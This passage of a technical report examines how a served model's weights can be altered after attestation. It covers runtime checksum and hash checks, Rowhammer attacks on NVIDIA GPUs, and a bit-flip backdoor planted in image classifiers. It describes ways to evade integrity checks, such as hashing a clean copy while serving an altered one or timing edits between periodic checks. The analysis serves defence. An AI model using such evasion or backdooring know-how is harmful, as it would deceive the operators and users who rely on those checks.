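| Another customer using Rowhammer | the supported modes give whole GPUs to one VM, so no other customer shares the memory |
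| Compromised host software or firmware | the host cannot write to the VM's memory or protected GPU memory, and altered data on the encrypted link causes an error |
| Physical access | covers tampering on the link between CPU and GPU, but not probing inside the GPU package |
| Insider or malicious library | none if the code runs inside the VM |

The last row matters most for a server that has already passed attestation. Gu and colleagues point out that the confidential VM has full privileges to configure the GPU, so whoever compromises the VM also undermines the GPU's protection. The VM's own driver will encrypt the altered weights and deliver them with valid authentication tags, so the attacker doesn't need to break any encryption.

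Suppose a server starts at 9:00, passes attestation, and loads a verified model by 9:05. At 10:00 an attacker exploits a flaw in the serving engine and overwrites some weights. At 10:05 a customer asks for a new attestation report. The report can be genuine and show the same launch measurements as before, because the attacker changed neither the firmware nor the software that the VM started with. Repeating attestation regularly, as NVIDIA recommends, could reveal that somebody had restarted the server with different software or settings, but it would not reveal the altered weights.

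Attestation at launch also would not reveal a legitimate update of the weights over the network. If the measured image includes the engine's settings, a careful customer can find out whether the update feature was on at launch, but not whether anyone used it.

Detecting such changes would require a runtime check that reads GPU memory, which Modelwrap does not include. Running the checker inside a confidential VM would protect it from the host, but it would share the VM with the serving engine, and an attacker who took over the whole VM could disable it.

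### What NVIDIA excludes

NVIDIA is fairly open about much of this. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what its design for confidential VMs does not protect against:

- a malicious VM image supplied by the model provider
- vulnerable inference code inside the VM
- an application that logs its users' data
- a compromised administrator of attestation or key release
- side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing
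- physical attack

The operator can also cut the power or refuse to start the VM, since the design makes no promise about availability.

Three of these exclusions directly concern altered weights. Vulnerable inference code makes the 10:00 scenario above possible. A malicious image could contain code that changes the weights after loading, and attestation would confirm that this image was running. A hash identifies software but doesn't show whether it is safe, so somebody has to review the image before approving its measurement. A compromised administrator could skip that review and add the measurement of altered software to the approved list, and that software would then pass every later attestation check against the list.

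NVIDIA's documents do not quite agree on whether the design covers physical attacks. *Trust & Threat Model* excludes them without qualification. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only "sophisticated" ones and include "basic physical attacks", meaning devices placed on the PCIe connection or the server's memory bus to extract data or code. The boundary matters because someone who has the attestation keys can sign a false report, and in the TEE.fail attack, researchers extracted such keys using a device on the memory bus.

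The arrangement also depends on firmware that outsiders cannot read. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University had to reconstruct the H100's design from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages, and could not determine for certain which of two security processors produces the attestation report. NVIDIA's signature shows that the firmware came from NVIDIA, but customers still have to trust the company's account of much of what the firmware does.

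## Tests of checksums and hashes computed over the weights

Because attestation doesn't reveal weights altered after launch, researchers have built and tested programs that check the weights themselves. Most run while the model is serving, and most were designed to detect changes caused by Rowhammer. The researchers tested them mainly on image classifiers, some of them thousands of times smaller than a large language model.

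### RADAR: a sum with a secret mask

In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) first studied the strongest bit-flip attack of the time. Ten flips cut the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 from about 70% to 0.18%. Of 1,000 flips the attack selected in this model, 913 hit the top bit of an 8-bit weight. In the smaller ResNet-20, all 1,000 flips hit the top bit.

RADAR is a runtime check that concentrates on those top bits. An 8-bit weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, and flipping its top bit changes it by exactly 128. RADAR divides each layer into groups, adds up the weights in each group to get a sum M, and keeps only two bits of it:

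$$S_A = \lfloor M/256 \rfloor \bmod 2 \qquad S_B = \lfloor M/128 \rfloor \bmod 2$$

A single top-bit flip moves M by 128, which always changes S_B. Two flips in the same direction move M by 256, which changes S_A. But two flips in opposite directions cancel out, and a plain sum misses them. Take a group of four weights and flip the top bits of the first two:

| | Weights | Plain sum | Masked sum | S_A, S_B of the masked sum |
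|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5, −3, 12, −20 | −6 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| After | −123, 125, 12, −20 | −6 | −256 | 1, 0 |

In the masked sum, a secret key determines whether each weight is added or subtracted. In this example the key subtracts the second weight and adds the others, so the original sum is 5 + 3 + 12 − 20 = 0. The two changes from the flips then reinforce each other instead of cancelling.

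A key that added both weights would still have missed the change. With a random key, any two top-bit flips in one group have a 50% chance of going undetected. The mask helps because the attacker can't tell which pairs will cancel.

Interleaving makes such pairs rarer. RADAR forms each group from weights at a secret spacing, for instance positions 0, 8, 16 and so on, rather than from neighbouring weights. Two flips close together then usually land in different groups, and S_B detects each one separately.

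The check runs whenever the processor fetches weights from main memory, so it covers every inference. RADAR keeps the reference bits in memory on the processor chip, which Li and colleagues assume the attacker can't reach. With 512 weights per group, ResNet-18 needs 5.6 KB of reference bits. When a group fails the check, RADAR sets all its weights to zero. This restores much of the accuracy because most weights are close to zero anyway. After ten bit flips, it raised accuracy from 0.18% to about 61%, or to 66% with groups of 128.

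RADAR caught an average of about 96% of the flips in ResNet-18. On a simulated processor, RADAR with interleaving added 1.83% to the running time of ResNet-18 and 5.27% to that of ResNet-20. The abstract's figure of less than 1% is for RADAR without interleaving, which added 0.58% to ResNet-18. In the same simulation, a cyclic redundancy check, a stronger kind of checksum common in networking, added about five times as much time to ResNet-18 as RADAR did.

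Li and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method but not the key or the spacing. When the attacker added ten extra flips meant to cancel the first ten, detection fell sharply only without interleaving. An attacker can also evade the check by avoiding the top bit, but on ResNet-20 it then took about 30 flips to do the damage of 10, and a third signature bit can cover the next bit down.

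RADAR is still poorly suited to detecting other kinds of tampering. Changing M by 1 alters the signature only about once in 128 times, so a small edit to a single weight would usually go undetected. The 16-bit key has 65,536 possible values, which is tiny by cryptographic standards. At two bits per 512 weights, the signatures for a model with 70 billion weights would take up 34 MB, far more than the few kilobytes the design keeps in protected memory.

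### HASHTAG: a better function over fewer layers

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) replaces the sum with a short hash and computes it only over the layers that an attacker would most likely target. It is also a runtime check, repeated at each inference.

The method uses a Pearson hash, which keeps a running value h of one byte. It also needs a table T that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. For each weight x,

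$$h_{\text{new}} = T[h_{\text{old}} \oplus x]$$

where ⊕ produces a 1 in each position where two bytes differ. Suppose exactly one weight changes. The running value then differs from that point on, and it can't return to its original course, because T never gives the same output for two different inputs. The hash therefore detects every change to a single weight. If two or more weights change, a later change can undo the effect of an earlier one by chance, with a probability of 1/256, or about 0.4%. Trials on random data gave the same rate.

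HASHTAG chooses the layers by estimating how much the model's error would change if each weight switched sign, then ranking each layer by its five most sensitive weights. The operator feeds the weights into the hash in a secret order and keeps the expected results in on-chip memory. Javaheripi and Koushanfar argue that even on a device without such memory, secrets smaller than 5 KB are hard to attack with Rowhammer.

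The researchers ran 50 attacks on each of six image classifiers. Hashing one to three layers detected every attack on five of the models. For MobileNetV2, hashing three layers detected 96.2% of the attacks, and hashing five detected all of them. There were no false alarms, because unchanged weights always give the same hash. On a small NVIDIA Jetson board, the hashing took 0.1 to 1.8 milliseconds, under 1% of the time the GPU needed to run the model.

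Javaheripi and Koushanfar say that their attacker knows which layers HASHTAG hashes, but they measured its perfect detection rate with published attack code that doesn't use this knowledge. HASHTAG can't detect changes to layers it doesn't hash. They also report that HASHTAG runs about 180 times faster than RADAR, but in that comparison it hashed only seven or eight layers, while RADAR covered them all.

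The check also depends on keeping the table and the order secret. Anyone who learned both could immediately work out a compensating change, which they could not do with a cryptographic hash.

### BitShield: guarding the code that does the checking

RADAR and HASHTAG both assume that the checking program itself stays intact. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *BITSHIELD*, showed that this assumption is fragile for models compiled into standalone programs. They flipped every bit of the code in 13 such programs, one at a time. On average, flipping any one of 2.9% of the bits reduced the model to random guessing. A single flip could also make a program skip its own checksum comparison.

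BitShield is a runtime check with two parts. The first computes a checksum of the program's code before every layer and crashes the program if the checksum is wrong. The second looks for unusual behaviour in the model. For each answer, it calculates how strongly the last layer's weights would need to shift to turn that answer into an even guess across all classes. It raises an alarm if the result falls outside the range the developer recorded on the training data, plus a margin.

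BitShield links the two parts by scrambling some of the numbers in the second calculation, using the correct code checksum as a key, and unscrambling them with the checksum it computes at run time. If somebody has altered the code, the second key is wrong and the calculation produces nonsense, even if the alteration also disabled the direct comparison.

Chen and colleagues tested image classifiers on a server's main processor. They simulated Rowhammer, using a survey of 40 real memory modules to decide which bits could flip. They counted an attack as successful if it cut accuracy by at least three percentage points without causing a crash or triggering an alarm.

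| Attack | Success without BitShield | Success with BitShield |
|---|---|---|
| On the code, for maximum damage | 100% | 0% |
| On the code, keeping the damage small | 100% | 0% |
| On the weights | 96.2% | 7.5% |

Detection explains only part of the zero success rates, because the simulated attacker found no usable bits in 47% of the 5,000 attempts on the code. On the weights, success rose to 15.3% when the attacker could avoid up to 90% of the bits that most affect the alarm.

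BitShield added 2.5% to running time on average and 8.2% in the worst case, which was a classifier with 1,000 classes instead of 10. This overhead rises with the number of possible outputs, and a language model typically chooses each token from tens of thousands or more.

BitShield's main limit for this report is that it never compares the weights with a reference copy or hash. It detects altered weights only if they make the model's answers look abnormal. A backdoor that affects only inputs containing a rare trigger could probably leave the answers to all other inputs within the normal range, and Chen and colleagues didn't test one.

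### SAVE: comparing with the copy in server memory

*SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checks weights against a full copy of the model in server memory instead of hashing them. After the GPU finishes each layer, the system copies that layer's weights back from GPU memory and compares them with the original while the GPU works on the next layer. If they differ, the system restarts the computation from the faulty layer.

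This makes SAVE the most exact of the runtime checks. It covers every weight, and it avoids the risk of missing a change when the altered weights have the same checksum as the originals. SAVE also protects the intermediate results between layers, partly by keeping the most sensitive ones in 6 MB of GPU memory that Zheng and colleagues assume is error-free.

Tests of SAVE simulated bit flips in vision, robotics and decision-making models. ResNet-50 kept its accuracy with SAVE after 4,096 consecutive bits were flipped, while the unprotected model's accuracy fell below 5% after three flips. SAVE added less than 9% to response time on four types of GPU, from an embedded board to a data-centre card, but 10% to 15% for a vision model in 16-bit or 8-bit form. It also used 20% more of the server's main processor.

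Zheng and colleagues designed SAVE for accidents such as radiation in satellites, so they trust the copy in server memory. They also ignore a bit that flips and flips back before the comparison, because this is extremely unlikely to happen by accident. An intruder could flip a bit and restore it on purpose, or change both copies.

They leave large language models to future work and argue that chat users can easily spot an irrelevant answer. That argument is reasonable for random errors but not for tampering, because the altered model may still write fluent and plausible text.

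SAVE would also be slow for large language models, because it would have to copy the weights back for every token that a dense model generates. A full-width PCIe 5.0 connection carries about 64 GB per second in each direction, so copying back 70 GB of weights takes about 1.1 seconds.

### Hashing on the GPU at load time

The two papers from October 2025 use cryptographic hashes and compute them on the GPU. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a load-time check in which the user loads the weights into GPU memory, computes their hash there and verifies the publisher's signature. Because the GPU hashes the copy it will use, the check also works when data goes from storage to the GPU without passing through server memory.

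Sentry gives each GPU thread an 8 KB block to hash, then combines the results in a Merkle tree. An alternative, lattice hashing, adds the results together, so they can arrive in any order. PyTorch, the standard software for running models, scatters the layers across GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi tried copying them into one continuous block before hashing, which needs as much extra memory as the model itself, or 8.6 GB for GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Hashing the layers in place needed only 54 MB and was usually faster.

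On a workstation GPU, this in-place version ran between 11 and 269 times faster than hashing on the main processor. The range is wide partly because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256, which reduce the GPU's advantage. Creating the signature added about 9 milliseconds. Four types of GPU produced identical hashes, so a publisher and a user don't need the same hardware.

Gan and Ghodsi's threat model covers tampering at any point before the weights reach GPU memory, but not after. Sentry shares this limit with Modelwrap, although it hashes the weights later. Sentry also assumes that the machine running the verification is secure.

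Spoczynski and Melara also propose monitoring during serving, but they don't report testing it, and their published code runs at load time. They claim to check each gigabyte in less than a millisecond. They support this claim with theoretical bandwidth limits and describe their scaling results only in general terms.

### How long a full check takes

A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 GB. NVIDIA's H100 can read its memory at up to 3.35 TB per second, so reading the weights once takes at least

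$$\frac{70\ \text{GB}}{3350\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 0.021\ \text{s}$$

One full read of the weights takes 21 milliseconds, before any hashing. A dense model serving a single user already needs about one full read per token, so a second read per token would roughly halve its speed. A full read every 30 seconds would take 0.07% of the time.

Hashing the weights takes longer than reading them. Gan and Ghodsi report that the main processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, depending on the algorithm. If the 26 seconds was for SHA-3, which ran 269 times faster on the GPU, the GPU took about 0.1 seconds to hash 8.6 GB. At that rate, hashing 70 GB would take about 0.8 seconds, or 2.7% of the time if repeated every 30 seconds. An H100 would probably be faster than the workstation card used in that test.

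This estimate also casts doubt on Spoczynski and Melara's view that memory bandwidth limits hashing speed. The workstation card could read those 8.6 GB in about 11 milliseconds, so something else, presumably the hash computation, must have taken most of the 0.1 seconds. Their claim of under a millisecond per gigabyte would require a rate more than ten times Sentry's.

Checking the weights with a cryptographic hash looks practical once or twice a minute, but not for every token. RADAR avoids reading the weights a second time by checking them as the processor fetches them. None of these papers tested that approach on a large language model running on a data-centre GPU.

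### What a periodic check can miss

Periodic hashing is most useful against changes that last, such as a backdoor left in place for a week. Rowhammer flips also tend to last, because an attacker who can't write to the weights directly has no easy way to restore the original values.

Temporary changes are harder to catch. If an intruder alters the weights for 5 seconds at a random moment, a check every 30 seconds has about a one in six chance of detecting the change. An intruder who knows the schedule can reduce that chance to almost nothing. Li and colleagues argued similarly for checking at every inference, citing an earlier attack that could evade periodic checks. SAVE's comparison after each layer still leaves a short gap.

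Checking more often doesn't help if the intruder controls the check. Each design depends on something that privileged host software may be able to change:

| Check | When it runs | Where the reference is | What has to stay trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | runtime, every inference | on-chip memory | the operating system's kernel, the key |
| HASHTAG | runtime, every inference, some layers | on-chip memory | the checking program, the secret order |
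| BitShield | runtime, every inference | inside the program | most of the program's code |
| SAVE | runtime, after every layer | server memory | the server's copy and main processor |
| Sentry | load time | signed record stored with the model | the machine that verifies |
| Spoczynski and Melara | load time in the published code | signed record stored with the model | the trusted environment on CPU and GPU |

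Li and colleagues explicitly assume that their attacker can't corrupt the kernel, since that would compromise the whole system. BitShield can withstand a few bit flips in its own code, but a compromised host could replace the entire program. The host could also keep a clean copy of the weights, hash that copy whenever someone requests a hash, and serve answers from the altered one. The correct hash would then prove only that the host has a copy of the right weights.

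Spoczynski and Melara propose running the check inside a trusted environment that spans the processor and the GPU. They list hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as features that depend on TDX Connect, Intel's planned extension of its confidential VMs to other devices. This design would protect the check from the host, but not from malicious code already inside the environment.

### Finding the right reference value

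The publisher's hash rarely matches the weights in GPU memory, so the operator usually needs new reference values, which depend on how the server stores the model.

When a model is split across GPUs (sharded), each slice needs its own hash, and moving the model from four GPUs to eight changes every slice. A Merkle tree can combine the hashes from all the GPUs into one root, but that root will match the publisher's only if both sides divided the weights into the same blocks. Sentry's signed hashes would also stop matching if a serving engine fused or rearranged layers after loading, because they cover the weights as PyTorch loads them.

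Each quantised version also needs its own reference, and the operator has to either trust the conversion or repeat it and get exactly the same bytes. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that an operator with 10,000 model variants averaging 50 GB each would need 50 to 100 hours to hash them one after another on a main processor.

Adapters are small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for some task. In the common LoRA method, the effective weights are

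$$W' = W + BA$$

where W is the original matrix and B and A are two much smaller ones. If the server keeps the adapter separate, W still matches its old hash, but the operator also has to check A and B and record which adapter belongs with which model. Otherwise every file could pass while the server applies the wrong adapter. If the server merges the adapter into the model, W changes and needs a new reference.

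Sentry hashes each layer separately. When a developer fine-tunes only a few layers, the hashes of the others stay the same, so a user can confirm that those layers still match the original model.

### Checking the outputs instead

Some methods try to infer from a model's outputs whether the right weights are running, which lets an outsider check a server without access to its memory. PublicCheck sends a classifier inputs chosen so that its answers are likely to change if the model does. TOPLOC has the provider supply a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values for each response, which a verifier compares with values from a trusted copy. DiFR compares the tokens the provider returned with those a trusted copy would choose using the same random seed.

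These methods can expose a provider that has substituted a smaller model or quantised the weights more heavily than promised. They also avoid the problem of a host hashing one copy and serving another, as long as the verifier examines real responses. A host that recognises PublicCheck's test inputs could send only those to a clean copy. TOPLOC and DiFR have to tolerate small numerical differences between GPUs, so they can miss a small enough change to the weights. A backdoor can also go unnoticed unless the verifier examines a response that it affected. When the outputs differ, the cause may be tampering, a software bug or a wrong setting, so somebody still has to inspect the server.

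## Experiments that flipped bits in GPU memory

Accessing a row of memory cells slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. Rowhammer exploits this by accessing rows so often that a bit in a neighbouring row flips before the memory's next refresh. The attacker never writes to the victim's row, so restrictions on who may write to it don't stop the attack. Researchers first reported the effect in 2014, in the main memory of ordinary computers. On the GPU used in most of the experiments below, a refresh reaches every row about every 23 milliseconds, and Lin and colleagues needed at least 12,300 accesses to one row in that time to flip a bit. Memory chips also have a built-in defence that looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but all the successful attacks described here got past it.

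### GPUHammer: eight flips on one card

In *GPUHammer* (July 2025), Lin and colleagues tested three NVIDIA GPUs with ECC turned off: an RTX A6000 workstation card and a laptop RTX 3080, both with GDDR6 memory, and a data-centre A100 with HBM2e. They tested four memory banks on each GPU, spending about 30 hours on each bank. The A6000 had eight bit flips, with at least one in each tested bank, and the other two GPUs had none. Four banks are about 1% of the A6000's memory, so the whole card probably had several hundred vulnerable bits.

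The team could attack another user's model on a shared GPU only if the victim's software used a particular memory manager that NVIDIA endorses for machine learning. They left attacks on the standard GPU memory allocator to future work.

In the best-known result, described earlier, one model's accuracy fell from 80% to below 0.1%. The team tried four of its eight bit flips against five models with 16-bit weights, and the two that hit the top exponent bit severely reduced the accuracy of all five. The team moved the flip to a different weight on each attempt, and eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average.

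None of the eight flips could hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the attack did little damage to models in that format. The top exponent bit is in the same position in bfloat16 as in FP16, which the team tested, so the two harmful flips would probably be at least as harmful to a bfloat16 model, though the paper doesn't include that test.

NVIDIA published a security notice on 9 July 2025. According to IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, NVIDIA noted that the A6000 in the experiment did not have system-level ECC enabled. NVIDIA recommended enabling ECC, which would have corrected all eight flips because each was alone in its block. In December 2025, AMD published a bulletin in which it listed its own GDDR6 products and also pointed to ECC. AMD thanked Lin and colleagues for reporting the problem, and its bulletin reports no flips on AMD cards.

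### Three attacks that reached further than the weights

In April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported on three attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, that target the GPU's page tables instead of a model's weights. These tables are stored in GPU memory and determine which parts of memory each program can reach. A program that corrupts its own entries in the right way can gain access to everything in GPU memory, and sometimes to the host machine's memory as well.

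In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues also reported the first large survey of cards. With ECC off, 16 of their 17 RTX A6000s had bit flips, averaging 1,032 per gigabyte and ranging from 233 to 4,051. None of the eight RTX 6000 cards from the next generation, Ada, had any. Once the vulnerable bits on one A6000 had been mapped, the team's program took an average of 63 seconds to gain read and write access to all of the host's memory.

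In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues found over 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card. They used a single flip to gain access to GPU and host memory, and then full administrator control of the host.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) attacked an A6000 with ECC off. They chose this setting partly because two cloud providers were renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. They stole cryptographic keys from another program, read the weights of a language model, and took full control of the host.

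*GPUBreach* also cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero without touching the weights, by changing one instruction in the copy of NVIDIA's maths library held in GPU memory. A hash of the weights would still match after this change. To detect it, the operator would have to check the code too, as BitShield does for models running on a server's main processor.

Once an attacker has used bit flips to take control of the page tables, they need no more flips. Any later change, even to whole matrices of weights, is an ordinary write, which ECC does not detect.

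Whether these attacks can reach the host depends partly on the IOMMU, a unit that limits which parts of host memory a device can access. GDDRHammer and GeForge need it to be off, which Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes as the default BIOS setting. GPUBreach works with it on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some memory belonging to NVIDIA's driver, and the driver trusts the data there. GPUBreach corrupts that data to make the driver itself write to memory it shouldn't.

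| Attack | Cards with flips | ECC | Flips | Furthest result | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | off | 8 in four banks, or 16 per GB | ruined the accuracy of image models | not relevant |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s | off | 1,032 per GB on average | access to all host memory | off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | off | over 1,100 in total on the RTX 3060 | administrator control of the host | off |
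| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | off | 45 per GB | administrator control of the host | on |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | off | 72,768 to 377,552 per GB | administrator control of the host | on |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | on | 94 uncorrectable errors and 1 silent corruption | administrator control of the host | on or off, depending on the error |

The papers count bit flips in different ways, so their figures are easy to mix up. GeForge's 1,100 is a total for one card, while GDDRHammer's 1,032 is an average per gigabyte. Hu and colleagues also report 758 per gigabyte for one card in a separate test of four banks, and comparisons often use that lower figure. The figure of 45 for GPUBreach comes from a comparison in the *GPUThor* paper.

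### GPUThor: enough flips to overwhelm ECC

In *GPUThor*, made public in August 2026, Lin and colleagues found far more flips on four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards. Their A6000 had about 150 times as many as the A6000 in GDDRHammer. The paper's headline figure of up to 500 times compares its most vulnerable A5000 with that A6000. The increase brings GPU memory close to the worst published result for ordinary DDR4 memory, which is about 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

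The larger number matters because ECC on these cards can repair one flip in a block but not two. Suppose F flips land at random among the B blocks in a gigabyte. There are about F²/2 pairs of flips, and each pair has a 1 in B chance of sharing a block:

$$\text{blocks with two flips per GB} \approx \frac{F^2}{2B}$$

With 16-byte blocks, B is about 67 million. At GDDRHammer's average of 1,032 flips per gigabyte, the formula predicts fewer than one block with two flips in the whole 48 GB of an A6000. At GPUThor's rate for the same model, it predicts about 98 per gigabyte, or 49 in the half gigabyte that the team tested, where they found 53. A hundredfold rise in flips produces about ten thousand times as many double flips, which is why ECC withstood the earlier attacks but failed against GPUThor.

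| Card | Flips per GB, ECC off | Blocks with two flips | Blocks with three flips | Tested with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | no |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | no |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | no |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | yes |

All the flips in this table occurred with ECC off, so the double and triple flips are errors that ECC would have had to handle. Both triple flips were on the A5000, which the team could not test with ECC on, although CyberInsider says ECC incorrectly repaired them.

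With ECC enabled, the paper shows the team taking control of the host machine using only one card, its own A6000. The team could not enable ECC on the three rented cards, so the paper does not support some reports' suggestion that the attack worked with ECC enabled on all four.

With ECC on, the team attacked four banks of the A6000 and recorded 95 errors that ECC failed to repair. ECC detected 94 of them, and each time the card stopped all work until it was reset. This happened about once an hour. Based on an outside estimate that a cloud server takes 18 minutes to recover, the team calculates that an attacker could keep one offline for about 5.5 hours a day.

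The remaining error was silent. Three bits flipped in one block, and ECC treated them as a single flip, changed a fourth bit, and recorded a successful repair. The last row of the earlier error-correction example shows the same failure. The team had found no triple flips on this card with ECC off, so one round of testing does not reliably predict the results of another.

Both kinds of error can lead to control of the host:

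- The silent error allowed the team to take over the host even with the IOMMU on, by reusing the method from GPUBreach.
- Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in positions suitable for an attack. After detecting an error, the card let programs keep using the bad data for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped them. That was long enough to take over a host with the IOMMU off. This version also assumes that the attacker has already learned a particular address in the host's memory by some other means.

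The result with both protections on is therefore based on a single silent error in about 1% of one card's memory. It shows that ECC and the IOMMU together can fail, but it is little evidence of how often an attacker would succeed. Hu and colleagues found a seventeenfold difference in vulnerability among the A6000s that had bit flips, so another card could be much easier or harder to attack.

ECC still made the attack much slower. With ECC off, *GPUThor* went from an unknown A6000 to control of the host in about a minute. With ECC on, it took four days to find usable errors and then less than two minutes to carry out the attack. The longer search also gives an operator a better chance of noticing the hammering.

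Monitoring error counts would help, but Lin and colleagues describe two gaps. Only detected uncorrectable errors cause the GPU to replace a row, so silent errors don't show up in row replacements. The count of corrected errors also becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then mostly stops rising. An operator who watches only the latest total could mistake a stuck counter for a card with no new errors.

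### NVIDIA's revised advice

NVIDIA published new guidance in August 2026. OSG (2026), a network that pools computing power for researchers, summarises the recommendations:

- Enable system-level ECC on every GPU that supports it.
- Enable the host's IOMMU and verify that it is working.
- Use data-centre products where security matters more.
- Monitor corrected and uncorrected errors, unexpected resets and row replacements.
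- Review which users and workloads share a GPU.

The guidance no longer treats ECC as enough by itself, and OSG adds that a driver update alone will not fully fix the problem. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to the host. "Substantially limit" fits the evidence better, because in the A6000 test the IOMMU would have blocked attacks using the 26 suitable detected errors but not the one using the silent error. Fixing the driver flaws behind GPUBreach could close that route, but the attacker would still have access to GPU memory, including any weights there.

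OSG also tells its members that the A10, a GPU that has been in its pool, uses the same class of memory as the vulnerable cards, but adds that NVIDIA has not confirmed the A10 as vulnerable. *GPUThor* tested an A10 and found no flips.

### HBM and newer GPUs

None of these attacks flipped a bit in HBM on a GPU. The H100, the B200 and most other data-centre accelerators use HBM, so this is the biggest gap between the experiments and the machines that serve the largest models. GPUHammer failed on an A100 with HBM2e. GPUThor failed on an A30 with HBM2, in a test of 1 GB of its memory. *GPUBreach* states that HBM2 and HBM3 GPUs "do not have demonstrated Rowhammer attacks as yet".

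Rowhammer does affect HBM chips outside GPUs. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests of HBM2 in which flips began at about 20,000 accesses to a row, compared with 12,300 in their own tests of GDDR6. They suggest that the A100 may have resisted the attack because its memory has a higher threshold or a different built-in defence. Its on-die ECC could also have repaired single flips, so the attack may have partly worked without the team knowing.

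A failed attack is weak evidence that memory is safe. GPUHammer caused 16 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, and about a year later GPUThor caused 114,488 because the attack had improved. All the tests on HBM used methods developed for GDDR6. Vulnerability does differ between products, though. GPUThor also failed on the laptop RTX 3080 and the A10, which use GDDR6 and belong to the same generation as the four vulnerable cards.

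It failed on the newer Ada cards too, including the L4 and L40 that cloud providers rent out and the desktop RTX 4090. This agrees with *GDDRHammer*'s result on eight Ada workstation cards. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* reported that cards with GDDR7, the memory in many Blackwell workstation and consumer cards, also seem to be safe. Neither *GDDRHammer* nor *GPUThor* tested GDDR7, so there is little evidence for that claim.

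Lin and colleagues argue that ECC will not rule out such attacks on newer hardware. Error containment in data-centre GPUs makes crashes less disruptive, but ECC could still miscorrect three flips in one block and treat the error as repaired. Other researchers have also flipped bits in DDR5 memory that has on-die ECC. Both points are reasonable, but they matter only if someone can cause that many flips in HBM or GDDR7.

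### Who can run code on the same GPU

All these attacks start with the attacker running code on the target's GPU, which a person who can only send prompts to a chatbot can't do. GPUHammer also needed the victim's data to be in the same memory bank as the attacker's. Lin and colleagues say that NVIDIA's confidential mode prevents this, as does its Multi-Instance GPU feature, which gives each customer separate memory channels.

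The attacks on page tables can also work when a machine has only one customer. A program without administrator rights could take over the machine and then alter any model running there. Rowhammer therefore matters to companies that never share a GPU with outsiders but run code they don't fully trust, such as a customer's training job or a third-party tool in its own container. A malicious library inside the serving process gains much less from Rowhammer, since it can usually overwrite the weights directly.

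The papers show that different customers' code can run on the same GPU and that some clouds offer this, but they don't measure how often large AI companies allow it. Sharing is probably more common for small models, because a model that fills the memory of eight GPUs leaves little room for other customers, but this is a guess based on memory sizes. There is little public evidence about real attacks. TechSpot reported in 2025 that nobody was actively exploiting GPUHammer, but that was more than a year before GPUThor.

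## Experiments that altered a running model's behaviour

GPUHammer ruined a model's accuracy with a single bit flip, but users would soon notice a model that gets everything wrong. A model that works normally except on a few chosen inputs could mislead people for much longer. Several teams have tried to make models behave this way by changing a small part of the weights in memory. Some used real or simulated bit flips, and others used software that could already write to memory.

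### A backdoor made with real bit flips

A backdoor leaves a model's behaviour unchanged until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer to plant backdoors in two small image classifiers, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, which sort pictures into ten classes. The trigger was a patch covering about a tenth of the picture. When the attack worked, the model put a picture with the patch into one particular class, whatever it showed.

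The models ran from the main memory of a desktop computer, not from a GPU. The team used three DDR4 memory modules, from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. On all three, the backdoor worked on close to 90% of pictures with the patch. Accuracy on normal pictures, which was between 90% and 94% before the attack, stayed above 83%. The 8-bit VGG-16 lost only about two points on average, which an operator could easily overlook, and the 8-bit ResNet-20 lost about five.

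The 90% figure overstates what the bit flips contributed, because the patch was already effective without them. With no weights altered, the patch made the 8-bit version of ResNet-20 assign 62% of pictures to the chosen class, and the 32-bit version 49%. Bit flips on one module raised these rates to 95% and 90%.

Roy and colleagues also tried an earlier attack, OneFlip, which in theory needs only one bit flip. Hammering real memory flipped other bits as well, and VGG-16's accuracy on normal pictures fell to between 52.5% and 75.2%, depending on the memory module. A rival team ran this test, but it shows a weakness of any simulation in which only the chosen bits change.

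The attacker in these experiments has an ordinary user account on the same machine and a full copy of the model. They also need time beforehand to map the memory module's weak cells, and some influence over where the operating system places the weights.

ECC would have made the attack much harder. The paper doesn't discuss it, and the desktop processor in the tests, an Intel Core i7-8700, doesn't support it. The largest number of flips in the 8-bit tests was 434, spread over 22 pages of memory, or about 20 per page. A 4 KB page holds 512 blocks of 64 bits. If the flips land at random,

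$$22 \times \frac{20^2}{2 \times 512} \approx 9$$

blocks would contain two flips. Server ECC would repair nearly all the other flips and report these nine blocks as uncorrectable, which would probably stop the program.

The flips never reach the disk, so reloading the model from disk removes them. Reloading also destroys the evidence, so an investigator would need to save or hash the running copy first. A restart may leave the flips in place if they are in the server's cached copy of the model files.

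Roy and colleagues propose keeping weights out of vulnerable pages, which brought the backdoor's success rate back down to that of the patch alone. But the share of vulnerable pages ranged from 7.1% on one module to 60.9% on another, so the defence would waste most of the memory on some machines.

### Bit flips in language models

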